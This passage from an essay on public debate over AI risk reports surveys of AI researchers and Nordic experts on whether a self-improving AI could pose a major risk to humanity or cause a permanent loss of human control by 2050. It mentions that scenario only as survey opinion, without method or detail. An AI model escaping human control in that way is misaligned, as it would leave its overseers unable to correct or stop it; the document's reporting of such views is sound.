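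Some readers may have replaced suspicion of effective altruism with suspicion of Silicon Valley and AI companies. Digi24 describes a panic that began in Silicon Valley and spread through the West, which makes the fear sound American even without effective altruism. AlgorithmWatch and Grba already distrusted companies that warn about the technology they sell, and the most prominent warnings now come from those companies and their staff. Coxon anticipated this objection and insisted that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also gave up his job, which is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's essay.

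Researchers' opinions are harder to track than newspaper coverage, because the largest surveys predate the incidents and only a few smaller ones came later. In one of these, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and most thought the greatest risks lay in how people use AI and in its effects on society.

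In November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60 to 80 per cent. Others found the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a figure. The newspaper did not ask respondents what they thought of effective altruism, or whether the summer's incidents had changed their minds.
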